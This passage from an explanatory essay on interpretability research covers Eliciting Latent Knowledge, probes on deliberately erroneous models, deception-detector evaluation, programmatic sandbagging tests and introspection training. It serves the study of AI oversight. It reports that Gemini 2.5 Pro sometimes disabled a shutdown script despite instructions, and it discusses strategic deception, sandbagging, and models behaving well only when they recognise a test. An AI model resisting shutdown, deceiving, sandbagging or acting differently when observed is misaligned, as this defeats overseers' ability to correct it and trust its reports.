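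Simple methods can also settle a question about motives. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. As in CHIVE, the evidence came from changing the prompt and rerunning the model.

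Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work in terms of understandable components. It has moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaved.

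*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once methods compete on practical tasks, work will survive if it beats the baseline, even if it produces no understanding. Its example is the natural-language autoencoder, whose text can contain invented thoughts and does not show which part of an activation led to which statement.

A state's usefulness also doesn't establish what it represents. In the imaginary model from the first section, the pairing direction would be more useful for checking facts than the verdict direction, although the model doesn't use the pairing direction to judge sentences. Anyone who relied on it to learn what the model treats as true would be wrong about Bissau. Similarly, in the Sonnet 4.5 result, misaligned behaviour might also have increased if subtracting the direction had only made the model less cautious, so comparisons with other directions are needed to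 show that this one represents test recognition.

The DeepMind team anticipates part of this objection. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. It also counts a test of understanding as a practical task if the researcher uses an explanation to make a prediction and then checks it, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. A practical result can support a claim about what a state represents if rival accounts of that state would have led to a different result. The fact-checking task does not distinguish between the two directions in this way, but predicting the imaginary model's answer about Bissau would.

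### The vault and the camera

All these tests depend on an answer that people can get by planting it, looking it up or running the model again. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, considers the case where a model has information that its overseers can't check.

In the report's example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted footage and choose plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief might place a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft, because information about the screen helps it predict the footage, but the footage would look normal.

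The overseers would like to ask the predictor what has happened. They therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Their training examples are cases in which they are sure of the answer. If z stands for the predictor's activations and q for a question, at least two different reporters could result:

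translator(z, q) = the answer to q according to what the predictor represents in z

simulator(z, q) = the answer a person would give after watching the footage predicted from z

Both can obtain their answers from the same activations. The table shows what they would say if the predictor is right about the diamond.

| What happens | Diamond in the vault | Diamond visible in the footage | Translator | Simulator |
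|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera | no | yes | no | yes |

The overseers can confidently label the first two cases, and both reporters answer them correctly, so more examples of the same kind won't distinguish the reporters. If a case like the third is included in the training data, the overseers will label it "yes". The simulator will then fit the labels better than the translator, and training will favour it.

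This is a particularly hard case of the identifiability problem. In the adding network, a researcher could distinguish rival explanations by choosing a better pair of inputs. Here, people know which inputs would separate the two reporters but can't label those inputs. The pairing direction carries a similar risk, but a researcher can detect it by checking an atlas and the model's own answers about Bissau.

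Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the translator, and test each by looking for a possible network in which it would fail. Preferring the simpler reporter could fail even though a model of a human observer seems complicated, because a very capable predictor might describe the world in terms so unlike ours that a translator would be even more complicated. The complexity of the human observer would stay the same, so beyond some point the simulator would be simpler than the translator. Checking answers for consistency doesn't solve the problem either, because a person who has been fooled by a screen can give perfectly consistent answers about a diamond that isn't there. This is a further difficulty for methods such as contrast-consistent search, which look for a truth direction from consistency alone.

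The argument shows only that training could produce a simulator. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested a version of the problem with a known answer. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on the activations and tested whether these could recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the test questions were harder than those used for training, it recovered 75%.

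These results are encouraging because the probes could often still identify the correct answers on harder questions. But people knew those answers, and researchers had deliberately introduced the errors. A probe that works when a model has learned to answer wrongly for Bob may not work when a model produces a conclusion no person would have thought of.

### Deception without reliable labels

The same difficulty arises in evaluating deception detectors, which requires test cases that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field does not have enough such cases.

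Strategic deception involves trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Labeling an example as deceptive therefore requires knowing what the model treats as true and what it is trying to do, which are among the internal facts the detector is supposed to reveal. The sycophancy dataset from the work on truth directions has this problem, because a model that switched to the supposed expert's answer may really have changed its view. If a detector labels such a case "honest", the error may be in the detector or in the dataset's label.

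Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by telling a model to lie. They then know that its false statements were intentional, but a detector may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. They can also train a model to deceive, but this brings back the problem of planted secrets, because its activations may not resemble those of a model that began to deceive without such training. Or they can look for cases in which a model writes down a plan to deceive. These are easier to label, but reading the text would have been enough to catch them. A detector that works on these cases might fail when the model doesn't write down its plan, which is when people would most need a detector.

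Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several workarounds valuable but doubt that any is sufficient alone. Success on several imperfect kinds of examples would still be better evidence than success on one, provided the examples don't share a shortcut. For instance, if instructions to lie, trained deception and written plans all make a model's answers less probable, a detector of improbable text could pass all three tests.

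### Working without an answer key

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes turning questions about a model into experiments that a computer can run. To find out whether a model sandbags (deliberately does worse on tests), a program could give it tasks with and without the label "SAFETY EVAL". Another model would rate the answers from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled answers scored more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program would report sandbagging. Steinhardt, who leads this work at the research organisation Transluce, wants to train an overseer on the results of many such programs, so that it learns to predict those results and to find situations in which a given result occurs.

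This plan has the advantage that the training labels can't be wrong about what the programs output, though they can still be wrong about what people wanted to know. For example, a model shown the label might write shorter answers because the label suggests a strict format, and the rating model might score those answers lower. The program would then count this as sandbagging, even though the model had not deliberately done worse. With the question turned into code, the difficulty is no longer labelling the answer but deciding whether the experiment measures the right thing. That is an improvement because other people can read the code and object to it, but researchers still need to rule out other explanations.

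Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on CHIVE claims about themselves. Both became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting how edits to a prompt would change their replies, including in conversations from a new source. To test whether such training teaches models to examine their internal states, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training seems to have taught them how a particular model tends to behave, which a different model can learn equally well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the CHIVE pipeline to collect similar data on another model, Qwen3.6-27B.

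Samuel Marks, who worked on both CHIVE and the 2025 auditing study, argues that interpretability is most likely to help where experiments on inputs and outputs are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Ideally, researchers would make the test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changed, but it is hard to build a convincing situation in which a model could kill someone. Or a model might give answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice, even though the model itself represents the answers as flawed. CHIVE excludes such cases by design, so the tools could still help there, but its negative result removes a reason to assume that they would.

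In the first of these cases, researchers can at least intervene on the model. If a reading suggests that the model behaved well because it recognised a test, they can suppress that state, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and compare the effect with that of other changes of the same size. For subtly flawed answers, they can imitate the problem by having novices label the training examples and experts check the results. A readout that matches the experts' judgements where the novices were wrong would be behaving like the translator rather than a simulator of the novices. But it could still be simulating the experts, and nobody would find out until it was applied to a flaw that the experts had also missed.
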